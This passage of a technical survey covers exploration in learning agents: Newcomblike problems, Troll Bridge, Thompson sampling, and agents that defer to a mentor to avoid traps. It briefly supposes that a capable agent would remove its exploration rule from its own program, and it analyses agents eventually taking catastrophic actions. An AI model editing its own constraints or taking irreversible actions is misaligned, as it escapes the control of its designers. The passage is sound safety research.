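An exploration rate of 1/n can still be too low in the rounds that matter most. Suppose the most important decisions come in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. A trader that bets only in those rounds faces exploration rates of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which again add up to one. A more complex schedule covers every set of rounds that an efficient program could pick out. The designer gives these sets weights that add up to 1, and the agent explores with probability at least w/k in the kth round of a set with weight w. The exploration rates within each set then add up without limit, while the overall rate still falls to zero.

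This guarantee is about the infinite long run, and it can ensure very little over a finite period. If the powers of two have weight 0.1, the schedule does not guarantee them one expected trial until the 12,367th power of two, which has more than 3,700 digits.

### What an unpredicted act shows

Exploration shows what an act leads to when nobody expects it, which may differ from what the act leads to as a regular habit. If the two differ, more trials would not show what the habit leads to.

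Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an applicant for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code, and wants someone who would not steal even if he could get away with it. An applicant who steals only when a random device selects that action may profit, since the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may not think an isolated theft worth punishing. He therefore learns that stealing is profitable. But if he stole habitually, the interviewer would see that he was a thief and reject him.

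*Two Major Obstacles* applies the same point to a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar ability who tries to copy the agent. As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose both start out cooperating. When the agent defects at random, the opponent has not foreseen it and cooperates, so the agent gets 3 and learns to defect regularly. The opponent learns to expect this and defects too, which leaves the agent with 1. If the agent then cooperates at random, the opponent still expects a defection and defects, so the agent gets 0. Defection yields the higher payoff in every experiment, and the agent never connects its fall from 2 to 1 with its own change of habit.

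The same thing happens in a variant of the five-and-ten problem that rewards the agent for being predictable. The agent receives the amount it takes, plus 100 times the probability that its own logical inductor assigns to it taking the 5. It explores with probability ε = 0.1, split evenly between the 5 and the 10.

| The agent's habit | Bonus | Total if it takes the 5 | Total if it takes the 10 | Average per round |
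|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the 5 | 95 | 100 | 105 | 100.25 |
| Usually takes the 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 14.75 |

Whichever habit it has, the agent correctly finds that the 10 pays 5 more, so it settles on the 10 and loses about 85 a round.

Random exploration works like a randomised trial. It breaks the link between an act and whatever usually goes with it, including other people's expectations, and so measures what the act causes. An EDT agent that learns from such trials ends up with the same expectations as a CDT agent. A defender of CDT will be content with that, but Meulemans and colleagues recommend evidential reasoning because it lets an agent cooperate with its twin, and an agent trained this way no longer does.

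### Which policies a learner can settle on

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove a general result of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). They study learners that keep a running estimate of the reward from each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. The environment responds both to the learner's acts and to its policy, including the probabilities with which it chooses each act.

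In philosophical decision theory, a policy is ratifiable if every act it selects is a best act for an agent that follows that policy. Suppose a learner comes to choose only the acts it rates highest, and its ratings become accurate for whatever policy it approaches. Bell and colleagues prove that if this learner settles on a policy, the policy is ratifiable. If some other act were better under that policy, continued exploration would reveal this, and the learner would move away from the policy.

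In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 with probability p, the probability that the agent takes only that box. The other box holds 5. Taking one box yields 10p on average and taking both yields 10p + 5, so taking both is better by 5 whatever p is. Always taking both is therefore the only ratifiable policy, and it earns 5 a round. Always taking one box would earn 10, but a learner that explores forever can't settle on it.

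A learner that stops exploring can settle on the good option. Bell and colleagues show that its policy only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the acts it still takes are equally good, and any policy that always takes the same act meets this trivially. So forced exploration, which is supposed to keep a learner from getting stuck with a bad option, drives it away from a good one here.

Forced exploration can also leave a learner stuck with a bad option. In a coordination game that Bell and colleagues describe, the agent's partner draws its act from the agent's own policy. Both get 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and 0 if they differ. Suppose the agent usually chooses *b* and explores *a* in 5% of rounds. Its partner also chooses *a* 5% of the time, so *a* yields 0.1 on average and *b* yields 0.95. The agent will keep preferring *b* however long it explores at this rate.

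A ratifiable policy can be the best one, as in Death in Damascus, where the best policy and the only ratifiable one is to choose each city half the time. A learner that takes its favourite act except when it explores can't settle on this policy, because it always favours one city. Some learners that randomise more smoothly can. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational policy has to be ratifiable, so someone who would take both boxes may see the theorem as evidence that learners get Newcomb's problem right.

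The worry applies to less exotic cases too. Bell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which day it is, so they behave the same on both, and careful driving gets better results. The manufacturer then puts a fleet of careful cars on the road. Once drivers learn that these cars always give way, they start cutting in front of them, and journeys take much longer than expected from the experiment.

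One response is to compare whole policies instead of single acts. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners that assign values directly to policies converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives their theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly.

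### Exploring in view of others

If the problem is that nobody foresees the agent's experiments, the agent could make them predictable. In the variant with the bonus, a predictor that knew when the agent would explore would pay the bonus when the agent randomly chose the 5 and withhold it when the agent randomly chose the 10, so the agent would learn to take the 5.

*Predictable Exploration*, another online post, considers this remedy and finds two problems. First, an agent that can foresee its own exploration knows which act it will take, so its expectations for all the other acts are undefined or poor, as they were before it explored. Second, an agent that cooperates predictably in a prisoner's dilemma invites the other player to defect, so the agent will probably learn to defect.

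To address the second difficulty, the post proposes that the agent explore policies that respond to the other player. One of them, NicerBot, estimates the probability that the other player will cooperate, then cooperates with a slightly higher probability. If the margin is 0.05, then with the payoffs above, a player who always defects against NicerBot gets 1.1 on average, and one who always cooperates gets 2. A player who could see this would do better to cooperate, and the agent would learn that being NicerBot benefits it.

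The post acknowledges problems with this account. Agents that use a logical inductor to follow EDT or CDT would defect against NicerBot anyway. A cleverer opponent might also defect to teach the agent that only an even more generous policy will win its cooperation.

The post proposes early exploration to address the first difficulty. A logical inductor improves as it runs, so the agent can run it briefly, choose a policy using these rough early prices, and explore at that stage. Another player who has run the inductor for longer can foresee the result, but the early inductor can't. The agent then keeps running its own inductor and applies the chosen policy to the better information. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* develops this approach and argues that the early inductor's ignorance is an advantage, because it can still treat the agent's choice and the prediction as correlated.

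The weakness is that the early inductor hasn't learned anything else yet either. If the agent chooses its policy too soon, it relies on prices that may be absurd, but if it waits, other players can no longer foresee the choice. *Predictable Exploration* proposes choosing as early as the choice would be sensible, but concedes that it has no definition of "sensible".

*An environment for studying counterfactuals* identifies a further problem, which is that by the time the agent acts, the later inductor knows whether the early one chose to explore. In the post's model, the agent receives accurate prior probabilities and an observation that may reveal whether it is about to explore. If it ignores the observation, all its expectations are defined, but it loses any other information the observation contains. If it takes the observation into account, some acts again have probability zero, so their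 expectations are undefined.

### Troll Bridge

A traveller wants to cross a bridge with a troll underneath. In the *Musings on Exploration* version, crossing safely is worth 1, not crossing is worth 0.5, and being blown up is worth 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the traveller crosses because of an exploration rule.

Let ε be 0.1 again, with exploration split evenly between crossing and staying. A traveller who starts by thinking crossing is best crosses by choice in 90% of rounds and by exploration in another 5%. The chosen crossings always succeed and the exploratory ones always fail, so crossing averages 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. This is well above 0.5, so the traveller keeps crossing.

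A traveller who starts out preferring to stay crosses only when exploring. Each of these crossings ends in an explosion, so the traveller's average payoff for crossing is 0. Both travellers live in the same world and follow the same rule, and each has a stable opinion that fits everything they have seen. The one who starts out preferring to cross earns 0.925 a round, while the one who starts out preferring to stay earns 0.475.

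For the second traveller, exploration is worse than useless, because it produces a long record of explosions to support the belief that crossing is bad. Without exploration, that belief would merely go untested. A traveller who noted the reason for each crossing could see that the record covers only forced crossings, but would still have no data on crossing by choice.

*Musings on Exploration* argues that the problem is unfair, because a troll can be fitted to almost any method of learning by trial. Some methods begin with inflated estimates of acts they have not tried, and others add a bonus for the information an act would provide. A troll that strikes whenever the bonus is large can keep such a learner off the bridge. A human might fail as well, against a troll that detects the thought "I feel like doing something unusual". Since the troll attacks the experiments by which agents learn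 about causes, the post concludes that nobody should expect good results here. (Its readers disagree about whether Thompson sampling, a method that acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from the agent's beliefs, escapes the troll.)

Demski agrees about this version, pointing out in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that the traveller's failure depends on the opinion it started with. If the troll also punished anyone who crossed without a record of earlier successes, every traveller would fail. But then nobody could build up such a record, and staying put would be sensible.

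The charge of unfairness seems right if the story is supposed to show that agents should never explore. It is a weaker defense of exploration in the milder cases, because the security guard's interviewer and the drivers around the careful cars are not trying to defeat anyone's method of learning. They respond to what they expect others to do, and they don't expect a random act.

### The logical version

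The reply to the charge of unfairness is that the original, logical version of Troll Bridge raises a different problem. In that version, the agent refuses to cross regardless of its prior, because of its own reasoning rather than any explosion it has seen.

*Troll Bridge* gives the agent an evidential rule and a chicken rule. Under the chicken rule, the agent crosses if the probability of crossing is zero, and stays if the probability of staying is zero. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher conditional expectation, and stays if there is a tie. The agent is certain of whatever its logic proves. The troll blows the agent up only if it crosses because of the chicken rule. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying 0 and being blown up −10. Let L be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

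1. Suppose L is provable. The agent is then certain of L, so if crossing has any probability at all, its conditional expectation is −10.
2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway. It can't have done so because crossing looked better than staying, so it must have followed the chicken rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. So if L is provable, L is true. The agent's logic can prove this, because steps 1 to 3 use only the descriptions of the agent and the troll.
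5. By Löb's theorem, L is provable.
6. The agent is therefore certain that crossing would be a disaster, and stays.

If the agent's logic is consistent, it never acts on the chicken rule, so the bridge would have been safe. Some caution would be reasonable because the agent can't prove that its logic is consistent, but the agent in the proof gives an explosion a probability of 1 if it crosses. It would therefore stay even if an explosion lowered its utility by only a millionth of a unit. In that case, a traveller who thought an explosion 99% likely would still expect to gain about 0.1 from crossing, and would cross.

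Forced exploration doesn't help, because the troll can treat a random crossing as another bad reason and the proof works much as before. *Troll Bridge* makes a stronger claim about agents built on logical inductors, that one might cross safely for a long time, collect 10 every time, and then find the proof and stop. This claim is less secure, because the post omits the argument for it and whether the agent stops seems to depend on the details of the market. An inductor whose prices jump to certainty as soon as a proof appears probably does stop. A modified inductor that limits how much each trader can buy at once may keep crossing if it starts with a rich trader that backs crossing, but the argument for this depends on a step that nobody has fully proved.

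Several commenters on *Troll Bridge* defend the agent's reasoning, at least for an agent that acts only on proofs. Such an agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was safe, which would require proving its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, so if the agent crosses, its logic is inconsistent and the bridge explodes.

The post answers with the example of a chess player who sees that sacrificing the queen would force checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so the sacrifice would fail. According to the post, a strange move can be fair evidence of poor play to come, but not if it looks poor only because the player expects to play poorly after making it. The proof-based agent may have an independent reason for caution,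 but the probabilistic one could take a calculated risk, so its certainty rests only on circular reasoning. The agent that expects to find itself damaged if it ever takes the $10 has the same fault.

Unlike an EDT agent, a CDT agent can avoid the proof's conclusion, because step 2 can fail for it. Step 2 assumes that an agent certain of L can't prefer to cross, but a CDT agent's counterfactual expectations don't have to follow from a proof about what it will actually get. Demski describes an agent that has learned from similar bridges to expect 10 from crossing, and would still expect 10 even if it proved L. This agent would cross by choice, the troll would leave it alone, and L would be false. The proof therefore fails, and the agent never becomes certain of L. Its conditional expectation for crossing can also stay at 10, matching its counterfactual expectation, so a bookmaker can't exploit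 it.

A critic might propose a new troll that strikes whenever the two expectations differ. Demski replies that this troll would punish everyone who decides differently from EDT. Since EDT agents don't cross, nobody would have any reason to think crossing was a good idea, and the puzzle would disappear. He has not yet built a decision theory that behaves as he describes. The agent can't simply drop the chicken rule, because the proof that made it take the 5 would work again.

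### Trying everything once

Suppose an agent has ten possible acts and one of them is a trap that destroys everything. *Musings on Exploration* mentions launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward close to the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. If the exploration probability ε = 0.01 is divided evenly among the ten acts, the agent takes the fatal act with probability 0.001 in each round. It has a 63% chance of taking it within 1,000 rounds and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 rounds.

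If the exploration rate falls slowly, the agent takes the fatal act later but still takes it eventually. When the chance of exploring in round n is 1/n, again divided among ten acts, the agent has a 76% chance of taking the fatal act within a million rounds, and that chance approaches 1 as the rounds continue. With a chance of 2⁻ⁿ, the agent has about a 90% chance of never taking the fatal act, but the rich trader also survives. The trader goes bankrupt only if the agent keeps trying every act forever, and an agent that does this is certain to take the fatal act.

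A designer could exempt dangerous acts from the exploration rule, but would have to know which acts are dangerous. If the agent chose the exemptions itself, it would exempt whatever it believed to be dangerous. An agent with a dogmatic prior would then exempt everything it doesn't already do, because it believes all those acts are dangerous.

This objection doesn't apply to the chicken rule in its original form, as a commenter on *Musings on Exploration* notes. A consistent agent never proves that it will avoid an act, so the rule never forces it to do anything and only stops it from being certain that it will avoid the act. The rule therefore provides no observations, and the diner would learn nothing from it about the corner restaurant.

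*Musings on Exploration* predicts that a capable agent would remove any exploration rule from its own program because it would expect to do better without one. The commenter doubts this, because the agent might see that without the rule it could no longer work out what its other acts would lead to. Demski leaves forced exploration out of the theories he considers because an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world if it had one. His agents experiment only when they expect the information to be worth the risk.

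## Exploration guided by the agent's own beliefs

A diner who explores by rolling a die is as likely to try a dangerous act as a promising one. He could instead let his beliefs decide what to test, as Demski's agents do, but those beliefs may be the ones that need correcting.

### Experiments for the sake of information

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski describes a theorem that would partly answer this worry by showing that belief in traps is the only obstacle to exploring enough. An agent that believed an action was safe to try would then try it often enough to learn its consequences, without a rule forcing it to. A weaker version would assume that the environment has no traps and that the agent is nearly certain of this.

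Demski poses this as an open problem and does not prove either version. Leike and Hutter's result partly addresses the problem by showing that Bayesian agents learn to act optimally when they can always get back to any state and they look further and further ahead. Demski wants a theorem for agents built on logical inductors, and the strong version would assume nothing about their initial beliefs.

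He expects the theorem to need further conditions. The agent must get good feedback about its utility, and the environment probably mustn't be Newcomblike, because experiments alone can't distinguish between hypotheses on which an act's payoff depends on whether the agent chooses it. The agent must also care enough about the future, because it gives up utility to experiment now and benefits only later. For any fixed γ below 1, some hopes are too improbable to be worth testing, so the theorem can hold only if we fix the agent's beliefs first and then let γ approach 1.

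Even a proof of the theorem would help the diner only if he thinks the corner restaurant is merely bad. If he thinks its mussels might kill him, his staying away forever would be consistent with the theorem, even if the mussels are safe.

### Thompson sampling

An agent can also test hypotheses that it thinks are probably false. With Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, it tests hypotheses in proportion to how probable it thinks they are. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses the following version.

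1. The agent starts with a probability for each hypothesis about its environment.
2. It draws one hypothesis at random, so that a hypothesis with probability 0.1 comes up one time in ten.
3. It follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It continues for one effective horizon, which ends when the rewards still to come make up less than a small share of the discounted total.
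4. It updates the probabilities of all the hypotheses on what it has observed, and returns to step 2.

If the small share is 1%, the horizon is 44 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 459 rounds for γ = 0.99. The agent has to keep the same hypothesis for a while because some plans take time to yield reward. If it drew a new one every round, a hypothesis with probability 0.1 would almost never come up ten times in a row, so the agent would rarely finish a ten-step plan that only this hypothesis recommends.

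Garrabrant illustrates the method with a hypothesis that is correct except for its prediction that wolves will eat the agent if it takes a certain action. Suppose the action is walking through a forest, which actually yields 0.8, while taking the road yields 0.5. The agent gives the wolves hypothesis a probability of 0.9 and the true hypothesis 0.1. To keep the numbers simple, assume the agent cares only about the present round and draws a new hypothesis each round.

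An agent that maximises expected utility expects 0.1 · 0.8 = 0.08 from the forest, so it takes the road forever and loses 0.3 a round. A Thompson sampler enters the forest the first time it draws the true hypothesis, which happens in round ten on average. It meets no wolves, drops the wolves hypothesis, and uses the forest from then on. Its expected total loss is 9 · 0.3 = 2.7.

The wolves hypothesis is harder to test if it predicts wolves only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. A forced-exploration rate of 1/n might never send the agent into the forest on one of those days, for the same reason that it might never bankrupt a trader who bets only then. The Thompson sampler enters the forest on each of those days with probability 0.1 until it has tested the hypothesis. This takes about ten such days, so the test comes around day 1,000. On all other days the sampler has nothing to explore, because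 entering the forest is the best choice under both hypotheses.

The method still depends on the prior. The agent must give the truth a nonzero probability, and if that probability is one in a million, the agent waits a million rounds on average before it first enters the forest.

### What asymptotic optimality promises

Let V*(h) be the highest discounted value that any policy could achieve after history h, on a scale where 1 means the maximum reward forever, and let V(h) be the value of the agent's own policy. An agent is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if the shortfall V*(h) − V(h) goes to zero as the history grows, in every environment in the class. Strong asymptotic optimality requires this to happen with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only the shortfall's running average to go to zero with probability 1, and asymptotic optimality in mean requires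 the expected shortfall to go to zero.

Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments that contains the true one. This includes the class of all computable environments, in which AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't bound how long the agent will do badly first.

Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal. In one class of environments, a detour that has never been worthwhile may become so after some unknown step. The agent can rule out the steps at which it has tried the detour, but never all the later ones, so it never stops taking the detour, though it does so less and less often. Each time, with γ = 0.9, the agent's value falls 0.045 short of the best possible.

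An agent in a trap can still count as asymptotically optimal. To compare the Thompson sampler with an agent who knew the environment from the start, Leike and colleagues therefore assume that the environment is recoverable. Suppose an agent follows the worst possible policy for t rounds and then switches to the best one. In a recoverable environment, the future value it has lost by starting badly goes to zero as t grows. Under some conditions on the discounting, the Thompson sampler's average loss per round then goes to zero too, so a countable class of recoverable environments is learnable. Recoverability is a very demanding assumption for an agent with a constant γ, because the agent's horizon never grows and the environment has to allow faster and faster recovery.

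Thompson sampling can perform poorly even without traps. In a variant of another example from the same paper, the diner's usual restaurant yields 0.99, and he knows that exactly one of a hundred others yields 1 while the rest yield 0. If he always eats at his usual place, he loses 0.01 an evening, or 1 over a hundred evenings. If he instead draws a hypothesis each evening and goes to the restaurant that is best under it, he eats about 50 dinners that yield 0 before he finds the best one. For γ = 0.9, his own beliefs imply that always eating at his usual place is optimal. Sampling does better only if he lives for thousands of evenings and cares about the later ones.

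### Why the curious agent dies

If the wolves are real, the Thompson sampler enters the forest after about ten rounds, even though it always assigned a 90% probability to their being there.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves that every agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments has this problem. The proof assumes that the agent's true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to the maximum. For any event, the probability is then 1 that it either happens or becomes inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that from some time on, the agent no longer gets recurring, recognisable opportunities to bring the event about with at least some fixed probability.

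If we apply this to the agent's destruction, either the agent is destroyed or it eventually loses the ability to bring about its own destruction. The paper calls the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can act in the real world can usually harm itself. The term would not suit a chess program, which never had this ability.

The proof relies on an imaginary reward.

1. Suppose the agent has tried some plan n times and never tries it again, although opportunities keep arising.
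2. Consider an environment identical to the true one except that try number n + 1 leads to the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, and nothing the agent has seen rules it out.
3. In that environment, the plan is worth 1 at the moment when one more step would complete it. The agent gets less, and because the true environment has no heaven, the gap does not shrink to zero.
4. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in that environment, which contradicts the assumption that it is optimal in all of them. So it must try every plan infinitely often, as long as the opportunities recur.
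5. If one of the plans has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving 500 tries is at most 0.7%, and this goes to zero as the tries continue.

AIXI with a dogmatic prior didn't explore because it feared a hell it never observed, whereas the agent here keeps exploring because of a possible heaven it never observes. The paper describes how one of its authors, as a child, wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and didn't try, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

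The assumption about heaven is fairly mild, since it allows the agent to get the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as its value doesn't approach 1. A second theorem covers weakly optimal agents, but only for opportunities that arise in a positive fraction of rounds. Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, but the later paper lists it as weakly optimal and states that it tries everything whether or not there is a heaven.

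Neither theorem establishes how soon the agent will die, and it could collect rewards for a very long time first. But a designer who wants an agent to succeed in every computable environment has to accept that it will eventually try everything it can. To avoid this, the designer must either require less of the agent or give it another source of information.

### Mentors and advisers

An agent exploring on its own can't be safe in every environment. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows this with two environments. In one, act *a* yields 1 a round and act *b* leads to a trap, a state that yields 0 forever. In the other, the acts are swapped. If the agent takes *a* first with probability q, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − q in the first environment and q in the second. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, so the class made up of these two environments is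 not learnable, however the agent explores.

Kosoy lets the agent hand a decision to an adviser, whose act it then observes. In every state, the adviser must take only acts that do no permanent damage, and must have at least some fixed probability of taking an act that is best in the long run. In the example, the agent hands over its first decision and sees the adviser take *a*. A safe adviser would never take *a* in the second environment, so the agent knows which environment it is in and can take *a* itself from then on.

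The general algorithm is a cautious form of Thompson sampling. The agent draws a hypothesis and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, but before each act it checks all the hypotheses it still considers possible. If any of them implies that the adviser would never take the act, the agent lets the adviser act instead. The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

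Let α = 1 − γ. Kosoy proves that the total regret grows at most in proportion to α^(−3/4), while the total reward at stake grows as 1/α. The number of delegations grows roughly as α^(−1/4). If α falls from 0.01 to 0.000001, the agent looks 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on the share of the reward it loses falls tenfold, and the number of delegations rises only about tenfold. The proof covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and acts, and the algorithm must be tuned to γ in advance.

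*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proposes an agent called Mentee for computable environments in general. Mentee lets a mentor act when it expects to learn a lot, measured by how much its beliefs about the environment and the mentor would change. Otherwise it maximises expected reward. If its prior includes the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and its horizon stays bounded, its probability of deferring goes to zero and its value becomes at least as high as the mentor's. Deferring becomes rare because the prior leaves Mentee only a finite amount of information to gain.

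Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but it may still generalise badly and destroy itself when it acts on its own. In a test on a 10 × 10 grid with traps, it deferred to the mentor in 6.7% of steps and did better than Thompson sampling, two other exploring agents and the mentor itself. The mentor was not hard to beat, because it avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random.

Both kinds of agent need something to learn from the adviser. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that in general an algorithm must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. It can avoid catastrophe while asking less and less often if the adviser's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when no mistake is catastrophic. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via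 Asking for Help*, extend this to earning high reward in environments with infinitely many states, where the agent may never see the same state twice. Their agent assumes that what it learned in one state applies reasonably well to similar states, and asks for help when it has seen nothing similar. Over time, its average shortfall in reward relative to the adviser and its rate of asking both go to zero.

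Learning can be slow when states differ in many ways. The bound on total regret over T rounds grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions along which the agent judges similarity. To halve the bound on average regret per round, the agent needs 16 times as many rounds if n is 1, and about 4.2 million times as many if n is 10.

Mentee and the agents of Plaut and colleagues are guaranteed only to match the mentor. If the mentor shares the diner's low opinion of the corner restaurant, the diner and the mentor might both never go there. Kosoy guarantees nearly the best possible result, but assumes that the adviser sometimes takes the best act. If going to the restaurant is the best act, an adviser who never goes there doesn't meet that assumption.

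### Testing whatever promises more

Oesterheld and colleagues' theory of bounded inductive rationality has no adviser. In round t, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward as eₜ, and receives rₜ, with all rewards between 0 and 1. A hypothesis recommends an option in each round and promises a reward hₜ. The agent "rejects" a hypothesis in any round where hₜ is greater than eₜ. The agent must satisfy two conditions.

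- **No overestimation:** in the limit, the average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds is at most 0.
- **Coverage:** for each hypothesis, either the agent rejects it only finitely often, or there is a set M of rounds in which the agent took the recommended option, and the sum of rₜ − hₜ over the rounds in M up to T goes to minus infinity as T runs through the rounds of rejection.

An agent may keep turning down a generous promise only if its tests keep showing that the promise is false. Either condition would be easy to meet alone, because an agent could avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, or avoid rejecting anything by always estimating 1.

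Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it predicts, up to its total wealth. The agent takes the action the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, and every hypothesis gets a small allowance.

Suppose the agent chooses among the safe option that yields 0.5, the unknown option that yields 0.8, and a dud that yields 0. A different hypothesis recommends each option. In the same order, the hypotheses promise 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and start with wealth 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The allowance is 0.1 a round.

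| Round | Bid for safe option | Bid for unknown option | Bid for dud | Agent takes | Reward | Wealth afterwards (safe, unknown, dud) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Dud | 0 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Unknown option | 0.8 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Unknown option | 0.8 | 0.9, 1.0, 0.3 |

The dud's hypothesis loses nearly all its money in round 1 because its promise was false, so the hypothesis that accurately promises 0.8 wins the next two auctions. The dud's hypothesis can save up its allowance and win again by round 10. In the full construction, the allowance shrinks over time, for example as 1/n in round n. Over a million rounds this adds up to about 14.4, enough for roughly 18 more tests at a price of 0.8. The tests continue forever, but their average cost per round goes to zero.

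This agent also avoids the problem of Garrabrant's rich trader, who kept an agent taking the 5 by betting that the 10 would be worse. A hypothesis here can make promises only about the option it recommends, so it cannot bet against another option. It can outbid a rival for long only if it delivers what it promises.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the agent can efficiently identify an option that gives a reward of at least some computable amount whenever the agent takes it, the agent's long-run average reward is at least that amount. A hypothesis that recommends the option and predicts that amount never overestimates the reward, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent therefore learns to take the 10, and in Newcomb's problem it learns to take one box.

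The theory assigns no reward to options the agent didn't take, and a variant of Newcomb's problem shows why. If the agent takes one box with probability p, taking one box yields 1/4 + p/2 and taking both yields p/4 more. An agent that always takes one box earns 0.75, but taking both would have yielded 1, so its regret is 0.25. An agent that always takes both has no regret but earns only 0.25, so minimising this kind of regret would mean earning a third as much.

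The coverage condition doesn't say when the tests must take place. Oesterheld and colleagues rely on this to prove that two such agents playing a game can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, they could cooperate and get 2 each, or take turns defecting and average 1.5 each. In the proof, each agent tests more generous promises only in rounds when the other player chooses the reply that hurts it most. It tests them infinitely often and finds them false every time, although some might have been true in an ordinary round.

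An option that no hypothesis recommends may remain untried forever. If we remove from the example the hypothesis that recommends the unknown option, an agent can satisfy both conditions by taking the safe option and estimating 0.5 in nearly every round, while testing the dud now and then. Adding a hypothesis that recommends the unknown option but promises only 0.4 would not help, because the agent has to test only promises that exceed its estimate.

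The class of hypotheses could instead include everything computable within some time limit. The agent then needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses are allowed. For any option the agent can efficiently pick out, some hypothesis in this class recommends it and promises 1. An agent whose estimates stay below 1 must test that hypothesis repeatedly, so the diner does go to the corner restaurant. But the class also contains a hypothesis that promises 1 for entering the forest, and the agent will test it even if the wolves are real.

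## Comparison with other hypotheses that evidence does not settle

No learner can test everything it believes. A diner who has eaten at every restaurant in town still assumes that the laws of physics will be the same next Tuesday, and nobody considers this a fault. A defender of EDT or CDT may ask why an untried option should count against a theory of choice when untested assumptions like this one do not.

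The answer depends on why the evidence is missing. The agent may pass up an easy test, or the only test may risk a permanent loss. The agent's situation may let it observe only some cases. Two hypotheses may predict the same observations whatever the agent does. Or a false hypothesis may make the same predictions as the true one until some later time, which may never come.

### A cheap test that the agent passes up

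The earlier agent with γ = 0.9 gives the unknown option a 10% chance of being good and otherwise expects a harmless dud. Playing more rounds of the safe option would never lead it to try the unknown one, but a sufficiently patient agent with the same beliefs, with γ closer to 1, would try it.

The agent may also have a test that sacrifices less than trying the option would. Suppose a friend can reliably report whether the option is good. With probability 0.1, the report moves the agent from a future worth 5 to one worth 8, so the agent should give up as much as 0.3 to hear it, even though it would not try the option without the report. The figure is the same if the bad case is a trap, because the warned agent stays out, so traps are a special difficulty only where no such report exists.

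### A test that might destroy everything

The space around us may not be in its state of lowest energy. If it isn't, a violent enough event could start a collapse into a lower state, which would spread and destroy everything it reached. *Musings on Exploration* discusses a particle accelerator that might do this. According to the paper, the physical laws that would make the machine dangerous would probably show up at lower energies too, where an experiment is safe.

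Suppose the agent assigns 1% probability to laws under which the large machine is fatal, and 95% of that probability belongs to laws that a smaller machine would reveal. If the smaller machine finds nothing unusual, the probability of disaster falls to 0.0005/0.9905, or about 0.05%. Repeating the safe experiment can't lower it further, because the remaining dangerous laws differ from the harmless ones only at full energy. Patience doesn't help either, as with any trap. Whether this risk is worth taking depends on the prior and on what the agent stands to gain.

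A commenter on the post describes a case in which refusing the test is also fatal. In this case, only a controlled collapse would let anyone survive the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains. String theory allows many kinds of vacuum, and the agent can't find out which kind it lives in without experiments that might set off an uncontrolled collapse. As far as the commenter knows, physics permits this situation.

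*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a minimal example of the same problem. Like Kosoy's example, it has two environments, and the good act in each is the trap in the other. The agent has to move, so it can't stay safe by not experimenting, and no policy does well in both environments.

### How a trap depends on the list of hypotheses

That verdict depends on how we divide the agent's uncertainty into hypotheses. In the commenter's earlier example, action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and action B with probability 50%, and otherwise each leads to hell. If the two results are independent and we divide the uncertainty into four worlds, each with both results already fixed, the worlds have these probabilities.

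| | B leads to heaven | B leads to hell |
|---|---|---|
| A leads to heaven | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A leads to hell | 0.15 | 0.15 |

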